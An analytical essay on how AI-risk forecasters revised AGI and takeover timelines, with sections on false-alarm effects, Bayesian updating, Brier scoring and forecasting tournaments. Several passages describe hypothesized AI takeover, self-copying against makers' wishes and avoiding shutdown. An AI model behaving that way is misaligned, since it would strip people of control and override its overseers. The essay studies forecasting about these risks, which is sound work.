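Few people who warn of AI harm have published as full a record of their changes of mind as the "AI 2027" team. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list their estimates of when AGI will arrive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Each date in the table up to January 2026 is a median, meaning the forecaster thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing by then.

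| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | |
| April 2025, "AI 2027" comes out | 2028 | 2031 | Results from their first model |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: errors in that model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario; a new model |
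| April 2026 | About 18 months sooner | About 18 months sooner | Faster progress in AI that writes software |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the team) | As Kokotajlo | METR's report on Anthropic |

Neither man's median forecast was 2027 when "AI 2027" appeared. The year in the title was the most likely single year, which can fall well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an invention a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total chance first passes 50%.

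Newspapers missed this distinction when the forecast dates moved back. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a delay of about three years to a "doom timeline". Lifland and colleagues complained that the article had compared the year previously considered most likely with the date the new model produces when every input is set to its median. That date can differ considerably from the median of the model's forecasts. They also said the article had mistaken Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's opinion. But their own medians had moved back by roughly two and a half and three and a half years, so the newspaper's figure for the delay was about right even though its starting point was wrong.

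The forecast dates began to get earlier again in spring. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had been measuring the longest tasks that AI models could complete, by how long the tasks take people. Kokotajlo changed his date partly because new results persuaded him that this length was doubling every four months, not every five and a half. He also cut the task length he thought a model would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. Anyone can check the doubling time against METR's data, but the shorter task length rests on his personal judgement.

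In August the dates moved forward slightly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer, and became slightly more confident. But the team admitted in a footnote that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already thought. They also said that their forecasts would from then on assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, because they had been unclear about this before.

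The large change came in November, after METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026), every author expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development substantially. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's previous median had been about 2030. Kokotajlo had put the chance of progress as fast as that of the preceding months at only about 4%.

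### Following the audience or following the evidence

A critic could read this history as a search for attention. The team brought its dates forward after two months of worldwide talk about extinction, and Kokotajlo had testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) cites Gizmodo's remark that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do so, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. The people who raised the alarm in November were also not independent of one another. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo, Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra in quick succession, and notes that Cotra and Christiano are married.

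Forecasters would say that estimates should change when the evidence changes. But warnings would also change if speakers were following fashion, so a listener needs to check whether a particular speaker explained the change, dated it and named the observation behind it. The listener also needs to check whether the speaker has ever changed their view against their own interest.

Lifland and Kokotajlo document their AGI timelines very well, with records that go back to 2021 and 2018, but their explanations are more uneven. Lifland writes that he has forgotten exactly why his median fell to 2038 by January 2024. He thinks he moved to 2035 later that year at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. In 2021 he had allowed for the possibility that people who join the AI safety world are selected for expecting AGI soon. His move to 2035 is a good example of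 the social influence that critics of closed circles describe, and people know about it only because he reported it.

Pushing the dates back in 2025 was also at least partly against their interest, because it made their best-known work look less urgent and led to mocking headlines. But a forecaster whose predicted date is approaching also has a selfish reason to postpone it, as religious groups have done when the world didn't end on the date they predicted. Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2028 is better evidence, because he announced it in February 2025, two months before he published a scenario with 2027 in its title.

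The change of November 2026 suited people who want the public to be alarmed, so it fails the last part of the test. The forecasters did cite an observation, METR's report, although Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking the most important evidence in it. They also put their reputation at risk, because their date will prove right or wrong by the end of next year. Someone who only wanted attention would be safer choosing a date ten years away.

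Zvi complains instead that the forecasters were slow. He asks whether they needed people from METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about themselves. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report. A forecaster who can tell which way the next evidence will move his estimate should already have moved it, so a good forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable in direction. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later several times in a row and then earlier several times in a row, as they would if it updated slowly, although there are too few revisions to rule out chance.

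Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches the opposite conclusion using evidence from the same autumn. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messy. He cites figures from inside OpenAI and Google, including the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time, which grew much more slowly from June to October than "AI 2027" or METR's trend would predict. He calls the forecasters honest and often stunningly accurate, and thinks they should revise their dates now that they have better data. His evidence is a serious reason to doubt a date of 2027, but it bears less on METR's finding, which is about how fast models are improving rather than how much office work they can do.

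### What false alarms do to an audience

People may stop believing someone who keeps predicting new dates for a harm, even if there are good reasons for each new date. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, the tendency to respond less to warnings when earlier ones were not followed by harm. Most of the evidence for it comes from weather warnings.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004, when about three in four tornado warnings were false alarms. They compared places with high and low shares of false alarms, allowing for other differences such as the strength of the tornado. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher, apparently because people had learned not to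 take shelter when warned.

In experiments published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect decisions. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. They had a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, and the researchers varied how often the advice to use salt was unnecessary. People made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare. Making false alarms slightly rarer had no significant effect. Telling people the probability of freezing helped more, leading them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

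If that carries over to AI, warners who give a probability should keep their audience's trust longer than those who say flatly that disaster will happen. Someone who hears "more than 10%" has been told that the disaster probably won't happen. But that uncertainty is easily lost in news coverage, as the AI Futures Project found when newspapers reported its range of possible dates as a single deadline.

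Tornado warnings are a poor model for AI warnings in other ways. A tornado warning covers a named county and expires in less than an hour, and residents may hear dozens in a lifetime, whereas Coxon's warning runs to the end of the decade. The best-known AI warning that people treat as a false alarm came when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and that warning was not about extinction. Tornado warnings also come from a single agency. AI warnings come from hundreds of people who disagree with one another, and a listener may hold one person's failed prediction against all of them.

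People may not agree on what counts as a false alarm. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that residents' estimates of how often their local tornado warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate, although people in places with more false alarms did take shelter less often. After the attack on Hugging Face, one listener might decide that the warnings about AI had come true, and another that the danger had turned out to be small.

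### What a quiet year shows

A year without disaster should lower people's confidence in a warning, but how much depends on the size of the risk the warner claimed. Suppose a listener initially thinks it equally likely that there is no risk and that the warner is right about a chance r of disaster each year. A run of n quiet years is certain if there is no risk, and has probability (1 − r)ⁿ if the warner is right. After n quiet years, the chance that the warner is right is (1 − r)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − r)ⁿ).

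| Yearly risk the warner claims | After 1 quiet year | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| 10% | 47% | 37% | 26% |
| 30% | 41% | 14% | 3% |

Five years without a catastrophe greatly weaken a claim that the yearly risk is 30%, but barely weaken a claim that it is 1%. Hubinger's estimate of just over 10% within a decade is about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. If humanity survives to 2036, a listener who began at even odds between his figure and no risk at all should still give his figure a chance of about 47%. A few years without a catastrophe will therefore neither prove Hubinger wrong nor show that he was right to give only 10%.

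The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, which hardly any warner believes. Coxon, for instance, thought current models were too weak to cause extinction. On that view, 2026 would have been quiet whether or not superintelligence is deadly, so the quiet year isn't evidence for either side. This is a fair reply, but a warner could go on making it forever. To avoid that, warners have to name in advance something they expect to happen before the disaster, such as an AI copying itself to other computers against its makers' wishes, and the date by which they expect it.

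Extinction causes a further difficulty because nobody would be left to look back on it. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that survivors will therefore underestimate such risks. Other philosophers reply that survival is still some evidence of safety, because it is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one. The table uses the second view. Its figures would fall more slowly under the first.

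### Scoring a dated forecast

Anyone can score a forecast that has a date, a probability and a clear outcome. The usual method is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Because unlikely things do happen, judging a forecaster fairly requires averaging their scores over many questions.

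*2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts whose deadlines had passed. Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that during 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. None did, so he scores 0.36 on that question. Elon Musk had said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The review marks this as mostly false but hard to judge, because AI was far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Musk also gave no probability, so nobody can score his forecast.

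Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 has some of the same weaknesses. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one with intermediate steps would have been better. The author proposes a definition under which the prediction could be proved wrong, and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true.

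The AI Futures Project grades its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so a year of real time had covered about eight months of the scenario. By August they put the speed at 70% to 90%. They said their largest error was in predicting how much the public would be thinking about AI, which one survey found had not risen at all. They also conceded that the scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which did not seem to have happened. Because they choose which measures to include, they could favour their own forecast, but other people can redo the calculations.

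Kokotajlo also published an earlier forecast in 2021, before ChatGPT, describing AI year by year up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who missed the date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of those years. That praise comes from a colleague, Scott Alexander, who helped write "AI 2027". The record is a good reason to listen to Kokotajlo about how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to trust him on whether AI will kill anyone.

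### What the forecasting tournaments found

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people answered the same questions about threats to humanity. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The others were "superforecasters", people with very good records on short-term questions about the news. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, against 0.38% for the superforecasters, according to Longterm Wiki.

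By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did equally well overall, though one was about eight times as worried about AI as the other.

The specialists predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, though both groups underestimated it. On average, the specialists had given a probability of 24.6% to the progress that AI then made, and the superforecasters 9.7%. That counts against the idea that worried people exaggerate what AI will be able to do. But only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and those covered matters such as test scores. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the rest were about subjects such as renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons.

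Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters slightly overestimated AI progress on several benchmarks in 2025. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later. According to the article, someone could also predict high scores but expect human-level AI to take decades, because they think benchmarks measure the wrong things. If that person made the same benchmark predictions as someone who expects human-level AI soon, the two would get the same Brier scores and still disagree about when it will arrive.

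The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second project, in which 22 people spent weeks considering each other's arguments. The worried side, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether an organisation like METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

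Neither side had changed its view much by the end. They were closer on longer periods. The sceptics put the chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within a thousand years at 30%, and the worried side put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come, which forecasts for the next few years can test better than whether it will come at all.

### Paul Christiano's three years

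*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, at the first of three public lectures in Toronto, Christiano said his most important message was that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" over the following three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military.

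Paul Christiano is known for moderation, but his forecasts have changed a lot. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave very powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. When he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He called these numbers a way of stating his subjective beliefs.

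Infobae reports that he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration in AI from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, based on data that he said deserved low confidence. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he was alarmed partly by a surge of mathematical results from AI in October, which he thought surpassed the previous decade. He asked what would happen if AI research went the same way.

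His interests are mixed. He runs a research non-profit that could benefit from public fear, but he has no shares in OpenAI. When he joined its board, he said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Some readers of that statement thought his new position had made him soften his language. If it had, he was no longer doing so by November.

Some of his claims are easy to check. He told the audience that in a year AI systems had gone from acceptably completing under 2% of a set of freelance jobs to about 40%. The published figures for the best system are 2.5% in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026, so he was nearly right. If a takeover as he defines it happens by November 2029, it will be obvious to anyone who survives.

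Three quiet years would be harder to interpret, because he said only that the risk was "high" and that no model or past record could supply a number. If he meant the 15% figure from September, a listener who began at even odds between that figure and no risk should still give it a 46% chance of being right in November 2029. If he meant 50%, that chance should drop to 33%, which is still too high to refute him.

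He also narrowed the range in the lecture by saying that, for most people in the room, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. About a quarter of Canadians die of cancer. If AI killed 20% of them first, cancer would kill about a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is also 20%. His statement therefore implies that the risk from AI is more than 20%, but over a lifetime rather than three years.

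Christiano's highest figure, "something like a coin flip", applies only if the industry builds AI as quickly and easily as it can. He hopes it won't, and gave the lectures partly to prevent it. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him putting a similar condition on another estimate, a one-in-three chance within a year of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government if nobody slows down. If companies do slow down and nothing terrible happens, these figures will remain untested. Christiano could make his forecast easier to score by publishing separate probabilities for a world that slows down and one that does not, along with what he expects to see in each by the end of 2027.
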